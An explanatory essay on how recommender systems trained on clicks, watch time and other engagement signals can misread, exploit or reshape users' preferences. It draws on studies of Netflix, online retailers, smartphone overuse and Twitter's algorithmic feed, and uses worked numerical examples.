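# AI systems that optimise what people do, and what this does to people's agency

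## What it means to optimise behaviour, and why designers do it

Many everyday AI systems learn from what their users do. A recommender system, which selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user, learns from clicks, viewing time and purchases. Some companies tune their chatbots partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In both cases, the developers have chosen a number for the software to raise that can be calculated from users' actions. Such a target is a behaviour-based objective. Platforms use the word "engagement" for the actions they count as use: clicks, likes, replies, shares, time spent and return visits.

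Optimising an objective of this kind means adjusting the software so that people take the chosen actions more often. This practice affects much of what people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 80 per cent of Netflix viewing to recommendations, and subscribers watched some 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. Each subscriber had some purpose in watching, if only to pass an evening, which the software could not observe directly.

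### From predictions to a ranked feed

A large platform holds hundreds of millions of items, too many to score each time somebody opens the app. In the usual arrangement, which Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) describe in *Agentic AI*, one program retrieves candidates from the catalogue and a scoring model then ranks them, with further layers for safety and content policy. This process produces an algorithmic feed. A chronological feed needs no scoring model because it lists posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

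The scoring model learns from logs. Whenever the app showed someone a post, the log recorded whether that person liked it, replied to it or watched it to the end. Training adjusts the model until its predicted probabilities fit those records. For a new pairing of user and item, the model then outputs one probability per action, and the ranking program combines them:

score = Σ w(action) × P(action | user, item)

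P(action | user, item) is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on seeing this item. The weight w(action) sets how much the action counts, and Σ means the program adds up the products over all the actions. The item with the highest score goes to the top.

Suppose either of two videos could appear first in someone's feed. One teaches how to fold dumplings. In the other, a cook claims that nobody needs to wash rice, which tends to start arguments. A like and a complete viewing each have a weight of 1, and the designers are deciding how much weight to give a reply. All the numbers are invented.

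| Video | P(like) | P(watch to end) | P(reply) | Score if a reply counts 2 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumpling lesson | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Rice quarrel | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.93 |

With a reply weight of 2, the lesson scores 0.20 + 0.30 + (2 × 0.01) = 0.52 and comes first. With a weight of 10, the quarrel comes first by a wide margin. The order switches at a weight of 3.4. The user is the same in the last two columns, and the predictions are equally accurate. The formula counts all replies the same, though a reply can be a grateful question or an insult, and the reply signal is a current issue on X, formerly Twitter. The formula cannot include anything that isn't logged, such as whether the dumplings held together in the pan.

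A company therefore cannot learn from more data what its weights ought to be. It has to decide what it wants to achieve. According to Aridor and colleagues, Netflix optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings because they serve as proxies for keeping members over the long term. A model then predicts those signals, so the viewer's own purpose counts only so far as it is reflected in retention, the signals or the predictions. Gamba and colleagues go further and call the choice of metric a political decision, arguing that other choices were technically feasible and that the firm that chose had an interest in the outcome.

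### One hour in a video app

Imagine that Ines opens a video app at six o'clock to learn how to make dal. She finds the recipe within five minutes but stays until seven, watching videos of restaurant kitchens, a man restoring a rusty pan, and a long run of comedy sketches, each of which starts as the previous one ends.

Her revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from what she chose or did. Going by the log, she wants sketches much more than cooking lessons. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. If a survey had popped up at seven, she might have ticked "more recipes, fewer sketches" because she meant it, or because she was embarrassed or in a hurry.

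Neither of these is the same as her own ends, the goals and values she endorses on reflection. The next day, Ines may conclude that she had wanted supper on the table by half past six and that the sketches got in the way. Or she may conclude that after a wretched day at work she needed an hour of sketches, in which case the log was a better guide than the survey. No single measurement can show which is true. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, distinguishes similarly between behaviour, preference and value, and complains that researchers often conflate them.

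Agency is a person's capacity to form her own ends, choose by them and act on the choice. It differs from enjoyment and from welfare. A person could enjoy an hour on an app that she never really decided to spend there, or she could clearly decide to stay and later regret it. Only the first case raises a doubt about her agency. Agency is also wider than control over the software. Gamba and colleagues study what they call user empowerment, the capacity to influence how a system acts in line with one's own interests. Someone can have many settings and still keep using an app without deciding to, while someone with no settings can keep her agency by closing the app once she has what she came for.

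### Why designers rely on behaviour

Designers have good reasons to use behavioural signals, and critics of engagement sometimes pass over these reasons too quickly. The signals are plentiful, because every session produces clicks, pauses and skips without any effort from the user, whereas ratings and survey answers take effort that most people do not make. They also avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently, so that two viewers who like a film equally may give it different scores. Finally, they record what users do rather than what they say. Gamba and colleagues trace all three reasons to the technical literature on recommenders.

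The third point matters most. People shade their survey answers towards the person they would like to be. A viewer may say that she wants subtitled dramas and then watch baking contests four nights a week. She could create the same false impression in her viewing log only by sitting through the dramas. Because time is scarce, choosing one thing means giving up another, so a choice contains information about trade-offs that a survey answer does not.

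There is also a moral argument for going by what people choose. A designer who overrides people's choices to give them what they would want on reflection has to decide what that is, and will often get it wrong or impose his own tastes. Hiding the comedy from Ines for her own good would take that decision away from her. Anyone who objects to engagement as a target needs to explain how designers could find out a person's goals without dictating them.

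Behavioural data can also reveal faults in an earlier behavioural target. Around 2011–2012, YouTube moved from click-through rate, the share of people who click on a video when they see it, to watch time and session length. Gamba and colleagues report two explanations. One is that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and watch time was a more reliable sign that viewers thought a video worth finishing. The other is that longer sessions directly increase the advertising YouTube can show, and it was trying to make its advertising model viable at the time. Both explanations can be true. The episode also shows a limit of the argument from honesty, because uploaders can provoke clicks even though viewers can hardly fake them. Researchers still disagree about whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that hold people's attention but that they think little of afterwards.

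### What better rankings did for viewers and shoppers

If behaviour is a decent guide to what people want, better predictions of it should serve them better. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix during the project, tested part of this in an experiment that ran for 60 days between February and April 2025 and covered 8,559,252 subscribers. The control group kept the recommender as it stood before the test. The treatment group had the live system, with every improvement Netflix released over the period: changes to the model's architecture and training, new weights on actions such as plays, play duration and thumbs, specialised rankers for particular parts of the interface, and updated inputs. Engineers call this design a cumulative holdback because the company withholds a series of changes from one group and measures their joint effect.

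Subscribers with the improved system watched 0.37 per cent more hours, played 1.2 per cent more distinct titles and had 0.21 per cent more days with at least one play. The share of their plays that came from recommendations rose by 0.5 per cent. These changes are small, but they came from two months of work on a system that had been tuned for two decades. For comparison, the paper uses an earlier model-based estimate, which implies that going back to the main algorithm of ten years ago would cut days with a play by 4 per cent. The two months of work increased days with a play by about a twentieth of that amount.

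Recommendations moved away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles and towards moderately popular ones, so the extra viewing did not come from promoting hits. Recommendations of the most obscure half of the catalogue changed little. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all titles, fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and by 1.2 per cent for plays. Aridor and colleagues attribute this pattern to the amount of data the recommender has. With little data about someone's taste, it falls back on popular titles, while more data lets it infer that taste better and recommend less famous titles that suit the person.

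It is harder to say whether people saw better things or merely more things. The experiment had two proxies for how well a title suited its viewer: whether the person kept watching for 15, 30 or 45 minutes on the first day (or to the end, if the title was shorter), and whether they gave it a thumbs up. Subscribers in the treatment group found 1.3 per cent more titles that passed each time mark, and gave 0.57 per cent more thumbs up. However, the share of plays that reached 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that earned a thumbs up, while the 15-minute and 45-minute shares stayed flat. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the improved system drew people into additional, more marginal plays, but their statistical bounds cannot show whether the newly played titles were better or worse matches.

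Their theoretical model helps to locate the difficulty. A viewer gets a true utility U from a title, but she chooses by a decision utility V:

V = U + b, if the system recommends the title; V = U, if it does not

The bonus b is positive, and the value of watching nothing is zero. If a recommended title has U = −1 and b = 2, then V = 1, and the subscriber will play it if no other title offers more, although the title itself is worth less to her than switching off. Aridor and colleagues interpret b as the search effort a recommendation saves, and on that reading much of the extra viewing is a real service. But b could equally represent the pull of the most prominent spot on the screen. View hours rise in either case. Every outcome in the experiment comes from platform data, including thumbs ratings, so the results don't show whether subscribers were glad of the additional hours.

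Economists who study shopping have tried to measure what buyers gain, using consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would have paid for something and the price she did pay. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) analyses a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer compared personalised rankings with a bestseller list that was the same for everyone. Shoppers with the personalised rankings searched more and bought more. That alone would not prove that they gained, because a retailer can also sell more by steering people towards its most profitable stock. So Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov fitted a model of how shoppers search and how the retailer ranks, and used it to infer what the algorithm was favouring.

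Although the personalised rankings gave some weight to profit, the study estimates that they still raised consumer surplus substantially. It suggests that a self-interested retailer might allow this because customers who find what they want come back. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) summarises the experiment and adds that the gains were uneven. The experiment covers one retailer, and its surplus estimate holds only where buyers' choices reflect what they value.

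A smaller field experiment suggests how retailers and consumers may divide the gains. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) estimates the surplus from an online retailer's recommendations at $56,631, or 3.8 per cent of total sales. Two-thirds went to the retailer as additional revenue, and one-third, roughly 1.3 per cent of sales, went to consumers as lower prices. The experiment, described in a 2023 version of the paper, randomly showed visitors one of two versions of the website, only one of which carried the recommendations. For each recommended product page that consumers viewed, they viewed 0.63 fewer category pages and 0.14 fewer keyword-search pages. This saving of effort lends some support to the friendlier reading of b.

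Sellers, however, can respond to personalisation by changing their prices. *The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) used clickstream data from the travel company Expedia to study hotel recommendations, and found a trade-off between match quality and price competition. Personalisation helps travellers find a hotel that suits them, but it can also leave each hotel with fewer close rivals for a guest's attention, and so with less reason to keep its price down. An experiment that holds prices fixed could therefore overstate the long-run gain to buyers.

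In some settings, engagement is close to what the user wants. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, by Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, describes a recommender they built for Freadom, an English-learning app for Indian children, and tested in a randomised trial with 7,750 students. Personalising one section of the app raised engagement by 60 per cent in that section and by 14 per cent across the app. Over five months of continued use, the estimated effect on the children who received the recommender was 2.5 times the effect in the trial. More time with English stories is not the same as better English, but for a child learning to read, practice is the main reason to use the app.

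### Three ways the objective can fail the user

A behaviour-based objective can misrepresent what the person wants. Ines watched some of the sketches to the end because they were forty seconds long, and a model that treats completion as approval will classify her as an enthusiast. In a travel example from Uğurel and Yabe, an app recommends a highly rated restaurant across town, and the user sits in traffic and wishes she had gone to the café nearby. They propose subtracting the burden of the trip from the benefit of the meal, since ordinary ranking signals contain a lot of information about the benefit and very little about the burden. The ranking itself can also cause such errors. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which participants rated songs by unknown artists and saw them ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that got ahead early became more visible and so drew more downloads. Which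 songs became most popular varied widely between identical set-ups, and quality predicted popularity poorly.

A second failure can occur even when the prediction is right. The system predicts that Ines will watch another sketch, and she does, but she would rather have stopped four sketches ago. Here the objective rewards a lapse of self-control. Lerman argues that this is to be expected, drawing on psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic responses and slow, deliberate judgement. Fast responses are more frequent and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict, so a system that optimises for predictable behaviour will favour them. This argument describes a mechanism; the size of the effect has to be measured, and experiments on overuse in which people can limit their own future use bear on it directly. Richer data about Ines would help a system that misreads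 her, but it would also help a system that is rewarded for her lapses to find more of them.

A system pursuing its objective can also change what the person wants, which is called a preference shift. Lerman describes the loop that makes this possible: behaviour becomes data, the data train the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see affects how they behave next. After some months, Ines may have lost interest in cooking and open the app for the sketches. The log and the survey would then match, and perhaps her considered opinion would too, so measuring at that point would suggest that the app serves her well. Only a comparison with what she wanted before, or with what she would have come to want otherwise, could reveal a change. The Netflix model cannot represent such a change because it treats each title's utility to each viewer as fixed.

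Researchers have mostly tested these failures separately, with different methods. They look for misreading by comparing a feed with its users' stated preferences, and for lapses by studying overuse. Much of the evidence on preference shift comes from simulated users, whose tastes the experimenter can inspect. We can therefore infer little about one failure from a finding about another. For example, a feed that people rate poorly may not have changed their tastes.

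Not every failure reduces agency. Someone who scrolls past a poor recommendation loses a few seconds but can still choose as well as before. Misreading begins to reduce her agency when the feed is her main way of finding things and never shows the options she would have chosen, so that she can no longer act on what she wants. Exploiting a lapse affects agency more directly, because it leads a person to act against her own ends, although someone who knowingly puts off supper for an hour of comedy has exercised her agency. Preference shift changes the ends themselves, and whether it reduces agency depends on how the change came about. If a recommendation introduces Ines to fermentation, and she tries it, thinks about it and takes it up, it has changed what she wants and arguably left her with more agency than before. Those who propose agency as an objective disagree about where legitimate influence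 stops.

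## Apps that people use more than they want to

Many people say they spend longer on their phones than they would like. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) asked 1,933 American adults about their smartphone use over the previous three weeks. More than half said they had used their phones too much, 42 per cent said the right amount, and 0.5 per cent said too little. Those who said too much would ideally have cut their use by about a third.

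When people say in a survey that they use an app more than they want to, they may be expressing embarrassment as much as regret. The same might have been true of Ines if she had answered a survey after her hour in the video app. We need to explain how someone can stay longer than she wants to, and then look at what people do when they have a chance to stop themselves.

### An impulse and a plan

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will put it out of reach. A platform that judges what users want by their behaviour can make the same mistake. The paper models a platform that aims to make its user as well off as possible but can observe only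 how long she stays. The model leaves out advertising revenue to show that the problem can arise without it.

In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a person views a stream of items one at a time, and two processes in her mind determine whether she continues. The impulsive process responds only to the current item. With probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, the item appeals to this process and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the deliberate process compares what she can expect from staying with what she could be doing elsewhere.

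The deliberate process gives the user a separate reason to look at the feed, which runs out sooner or later. After each item, there is a probability q, called the span, that she still has this reason. While she does, an item is worth v to her on average. Every item also takes up time she could have spent on something else, and W is the value of that time.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, she is getting something out of the feed. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net worth of v − W. In the second, she has had what she came for but keeps going until an item fails to hold her. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

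expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers its value. In an invented example, q is 0.5, v is 3, W is 1, and the platform can vary only p.

| Moreishness p | Items viewed in a session | Value of the session to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11 | −5 |

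If a platform moved down the first four rows of the table, its sessions would triple in length, and each step would look like an improvement. At the fifth row, users would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate process decides whether to open it and foresees what the impulsive process will do, so someone who expects to lose by a session stays away. Engagement would therefore rise steadily and then drop to zero, which is how the model explains heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the most engaging feed a user will still open is worth exactly zero to her.

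Her foresight protects her from an outright loss only if she gets to use it before opening the app. A friend may send her a link that opens in the app, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat videos shared this way as bypassing the deliberate process. Suppose she has already opened the app and, for simplicity, that she leaves the first time an item fails to keep her there. Each item in feed A keeps her there with probability 0.5, so she views 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 items on average. Each is worth +2 to her after subtracting the value of her time, so the session is worth +4. Each item in feed B keeps her there with probability 0.9, so she views 10 items on average. Each is worth −0.3, so the session is worth −3. Measured by engagement, B is five times as good as A, and more data on session length would only make the platform more confident in that ranking.

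### When engagement is a good guide

Moreish content can also be good. A series that people find hard to stop watching may simply be better than the alternatives. In the invented case above, suppose that the average worth of an item rises with moreishness, from 3 when p is 0 towards 5 as p approaches 1. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where a session is worth 5 to her instead of 4. Up to that point, raising engagement also serves her better. If the platform keeps raising it, it will end up at about p = 0.88, where she views nine or ten items and gains nothing.

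Kleinberg and colleagues prove a more general result. Whenever the most engaging feed differs from the most valuable one, either the most engaging feed is more moreish, or it has a longer span and less value per item. The second possibility involves no lapse of self-control. If a cook had spread the dal recipe over eight videos, Ines might have deliberately watched all eight, though a single short video would have served her better. But where nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's welfare.

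A platform can't tell which situation it is in from session length alone, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other evidence it could collect. It could ask people how they feel about the session they just finished, because if the impulse to continue tends to outlast the interest (p is greater than q), longer sessions are worth less beyond some length. It could count how many people open the app, since longer sessions among fewer users would suggest moreishness. It could also suggest a break during the session, which would give people who are there only on impulse a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on.

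The Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues looks reassuring by the second of these tests, since the improved recommender raised the number of days on which people watched as well as the hours. But the test assumes that users do not change, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, they may open it more often even though they wish they didn't.

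### Recommending to someone who may be tempted elsewhere

The feed in this model offers one item after another. On a service such as Netflix, people choose from several titles, and they can also do something else entirely. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every option two properties: enrichment, the value a person gets from it, and temptation, its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest score:

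choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a low value means she chooses mostly by immediate appeal. The table shows four options for a student whose λ is 0.4, again with invented numbers.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Good thriller | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
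| Revising for an exam | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |

On a free evening, she will scroll if she doesn't watch anything. If the service recommends only the documentary, she will scroll, and her evening will be worth 1. If it recommends the thriller, she will watch it, and her evening will be worth 6. The night before an exam, she will revise if she doesn't watch anything, and her evening will be worth 8. The thriller would draw her away from revising, so the service would do best to recommend only the documentary, which she will ignore, or nothing.

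Recommending whatever is best for people can therefore fail as badly as recommending whatever they will click on. Anwar and colleagues prove that a recommender with full knowledge should choose, at each step, the available item that gives the user the most enrichment on average, after accounting for the chance that she does something else instead. To estimate enrichment from real data, they assume that people give enrichment more weight when rating an item afterwards than when choosing it. Under that assumption, the difference between ratings and choices provides information about temptation.

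In simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, this method did better than recommenders that relied on people's choices and those that optimised for enrichment alone. It is less certain to work on a live service, which would need some idea of what each user would otherwise be doing. A company that earns money from viewing would also have to accept less viewing on the night before the exam. Anwar and colleagues intend the method for services where people pick what to watch, not for scrolling feeds, where people have more or less consumed a post by the time they have seen it.

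### Measuring habit and self-control separately

Allcott and colleagues measured overuse in a field experiment between March and July 2020. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something now increases demand for it later. A self-control problem means that people use more of it in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Either can occur without the other. A violinist who practises every morning may have a strong habit and no wish to lose it, while someone who eats chips only at parties may still eat more than she intended.

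The researchers recruited American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that did not mention phone use. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Before the treatments began, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these. The researchers then assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other, so some people received both and some received neither.

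The first treatment paid participants to use the six apps less. For three weeks, they could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use, up to $150. They used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than people without the offer, a reduction of 39 per cent. They still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 fewer in the three weeks after that. Without habit formation, their use should have returned to normal when the payments ended.

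The second treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app, and any change to a limit took effect the next day. Most people could postpone a limit when they reached it, usually after a delay of a few minutes, but some could not postpone it at all. Nobody was paid to set a limit. Someone who always wants in the moment what she planned in advance has no use for such a tool, because it can only stop her from doing what she wants. Yet 89 per cent of the people with access set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. About half the time they saved went to other apps on the phone, for which they had been less likely to set limits.

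The payment's effect can continue after the payment ends only if past use affects later use, so a lasting effect is evidence of habit. Choosing to set limits suggests a self-control problem, because the limits only restrict people's later choices. However, some of the payment's lasting effect could come from learning, or from friendships on the apps that lapsed during the paid weeks. People might also have set limits to please the researchers or because the tool was new, although novelty doesn't easily explain why the limits still had an effect of 19 minutes a day six weeks after the final survey.

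The researchers announced the payments three weeks in advance, which provided a further test. Someone who takes her own habits into account should cut down before the payments begin, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants knew about the habit, since they predicted quite accurately that the reduction would outlast the payments, but in advance they cut back by only about 12 per cent of what full foresight would imply.

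Participants anticipated temptation better than habit. Those who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 4 per cent, and Allcott and colleagues calculate from this that participants foresaw roughly three-quarters of the temptation they would face. Kleinberg and colleagues model users as perfectly forward-looking, which is a fair approximation for temptation but a poor one for habit.

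### How much use self-control problems explain

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of people's use of the six apps. In their calculation, if the payment of $2.50 an hour reduces use by 56 minutes a day, reducing it by a full hour would take about $2.68 an hour. The time limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks, as much as a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have. If the limits removed all temptation, $1.09 an hour measures the strength of that temptation.

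Habit then magnifies the effect. According to the estimates, using the apps for one minute a day less over three weeks reduces daily use by 0.34 minutes in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. Each of these later reductions causes further ones, so a lasting cut of one minute grows to 1/(1 − 0.49), or about two minutes. The 24 minutes become 48, which is 31 per cent of 153.

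About half of the 31 per cent is a measured effect, and the other half depends on the model of habit. Under that model, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to prices and to self-control tools. Most alternative versions of the model gave a higher estimate, as did weighting the sample to resemble the American population.

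The effect also varied widely between people. Self-control problems added more than 100 minutes of use a day for 13 per cent of participants, and less than 10 minutes for roughly a quarter.

*Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), puts the loss from this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for all social media users in the United States. It compares this with estimates that a single platform gives American consumers between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in surplus. People can use something much more than they intend to and still be better off for having it. Paying people to reduce their use raised an index of well-being modestly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. The effect of limits on use was too small to distinguish from zero.

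The loss in dollars is small partly because people put little value on the extra minutes, since $2.50 an hour was enough to make them give up more than a third of their use. But the minutes still matter for agency, because someone who spends 48 minutes a day on something she would have ruled out in advance has lost control of a good part of her free time, even if she would put a low price on it.

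All these measurements were made in 2020, in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. Participants' answers about their phone use in 2019 and 2020 give little sign that the pandemic changed the size of the problem. The growth of short-video feeds since then is a bigger reason for caution about applying the measurements today. According to the 2026 brief, new features may have changed the nature and amount of overuse.

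### What algorithms learn from quick reactions

Lerman argues that if people act partly on impulse, an algorithm trained on their behaviour may learn their impulses better than their considered views. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea on prejudice, because people's snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than their slow ones. An algorithm that learns from snap decisions should show more bias than one that learns from careful decisions.

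Agan and colleagues compared two algorithms at Facebook. The News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people react to fairly automatically. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. They found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users the posts of their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users the posts of their Hindu friends. They could not detect any such bias in People You May Know.

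The argument predicts this pattern, but the two products differ in more than how quickly people choose. The News Feed ranks people the user already knows, while the other algorithm looks for people she might like to add. Sending a friend request is also rarer and more public than pausing over a post. Any of these differences could affect what an algorithm learns. Failing to detect a bias is also weaker evidence than showing that there is none. In July 2025, Agan (2025) registered online laboratory experiments on the same idea. In a laboratory, researchers can vary how quickly people choose and keep everything else the same.

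According to a summary of the study from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the researchers treat slow decisions as people's true preferences only for convenience, and accept that nobody can know for certain what a person truly wants. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise treat the deliberate process as the real person, and Allcott and colleagues treat what people would have chosen in advance as what they really want. But plans can be mistaken too, as Ines's was if she really needed the hour of comedy.

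The time limits show how hard it can be to settle this from behaviour. If people had kept strictly to the limits they set, they would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use. The actual reduction was 22 minutes, mainly because people postponed their limits. Some postponements were presumably lapses, and others were sensible exceptions, such as finishing a conversation with a friend. Only about 4 per cent of people switched the limits off permanently, so most seem to have still wanted them on reflection, even on days when they made an exception.

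### Whether the ranking is to blame

Allcott and colleagues measured people's use of whole apps, which depends on notifications, messages from friends, autoplay and boredom as well as the order of the posts. So even together, these findings don't show that behaviour-based ranking causes a third of social media use. Participants restricted Facebook most and web browsers second, ahead of YouTube and Instagram. A browser has no feed to rank, though it can lead to sites that have one. People can evidently lose control of their time on software that has no behaviour-based objective.

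Kleinberg and colleagues use a model to show that such an objective could make the problem worse, but not how often it does. The comparison of Facebook's two algorithms is closer to a test of ranking, although it concerns which friends people see, not how long they stay. A more direct test would randomly assign users of one app to different ranking objectives and offer all of them time limits. If ranking by engagement causes overuse, the people assigned to it should set tighter limits and pay more to keep them. Regulators who accuse a platform of encouraging compulsive use need to separate the same causes.

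People also stay on an app because others do. Bursztyn and co-authors call this a collective trap. Suppose Ines belongs to a supper club that arranges its meetings in an app. She might prefer that no member used it, but while the others do, leaving would mean missing the suppers. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the others' presence on the app lowers W, the value of being elsewhere, so she opens a feed that she would otherwise refuse. She is making a considered choice, and a time limit would not help her.

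Allcott and colleagues leave such effects out of their 31 per cent. They point out that if one person's use increases other people's, self-control problems will raise total use by more than they estimate. A member of the supper club who can't stop using the app gives the others another reason to keep it, including those who have no self-control problems. Ines could leave without losing much only if the rest of the club left with her.

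## X's feed compared with what its users say they want

Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to assign people at random to different rankings. On X, they can make a simpler comparison without it, because every user has two feeds. An algorithm selects the posts in the For You feed, while the Following feed shows posts from accounts the user follows. Researchers can collect both feeds from the same person at the same time and assess which is closer to what she says she wants.

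### Rating posts from both feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares Twitter's feed with what its users said they wanted in February 2023, a few months before Twitter became X. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts in their algorithmic feed and hid those posts from them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements.

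The participant then saw all these posts mixed together in random order and answered the same questions about each. She said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, how the post made her feel, and whether it was about a political or social issue. If it was, she also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether it changed how she felt about people on the left and the right. Finally, she said whether she wanted to be shown posts like it when she used Twitter. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 sets of answers, according to the audit's preprint (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

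The final question helps because users may want an angry feed. Someone may follow a columnist for her furious posts and skip the rest. An algorithm that promotes the furious posts would then show that user what they would have picked if they could choose individual posts. We would expect that user to say they want the algorithm's selection more than the newest posts.

### Political posts and all the others

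Participants rated the anger expressed in the algorithm's posts 0.47 standard deviations higher than in the chronological feed, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between different users' chronological feeds. Partisanship and hostility towards the other side were each 0.24 higher. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). They also reported more of all four emotions, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier but less angry, since platforms test their rankings for whether users come back.

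Political posts on Twitter were often angry even in the chronological feeds, where 52 per cent expressed some anger. The algorithm raised that share to 62 per cent, and raised the share expressing hostility to the other side from 37 to 44 per cent. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, rate the posts, with similar results.

When participants said whether they wanted posts like these, their answers depended on the subject. The table gives percentages from the preprint.

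| Wants posts like this? | All posts, chronological | All posts, algorithmic | Political posts, chronological | Political posts, algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 63 | 65 | 60 | 56 |
| Indifferent | 24 | 22 | 24 | 22 |
| No | 13 | 13 | 16 | 22 |

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. If they did so because the feed better matched what they wanted, we would expect a clearer preference for the algorithm's choices.

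Even so, participants wanted more than half of the political posts the algorithm chose. About 30 per cent of the feeds contained no political posts. The audit gives no reason to think that the ranking was worse than a chronological list for someone who uses Twitter to follow basketball.

The ranking may have depended on more than users' behaviour. Posts by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the algorithmic ones, where they made up about 8 per cent of the posts collected. During the study, the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's posts, which he denied. If the report was right, participants saw some posts because Musk wanted them promoted, rather than because the algorithm predicted engagement.

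The sample was also younger than Twitter's American users as a whole, and 77 per cent of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. They rated posts immediately after reading them, so we cannot tell from the audit whether their feelings about opponents lasted.

### A feed built from people's answers

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the posts each participant had rated. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want more like it. They then kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random.

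| Average per post | Chronological | Twitter's algorithm | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Share hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Change in feeling about opponents (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Reader wants such posts (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The last row was bound to improve because the researchers used those answers to choose the posts. The other rows are more informative. The new feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's and made people happier, but it was still slightly angrier than a chronological list.

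However, the new feed reduced only the attacks on the reader's own side, because it contained fewer posts from her opponents. Attacks on her opponents remained about as common as before. The new feed and Twitter's algorithm did not differ significantly in their effect on how people felt about their opponents.

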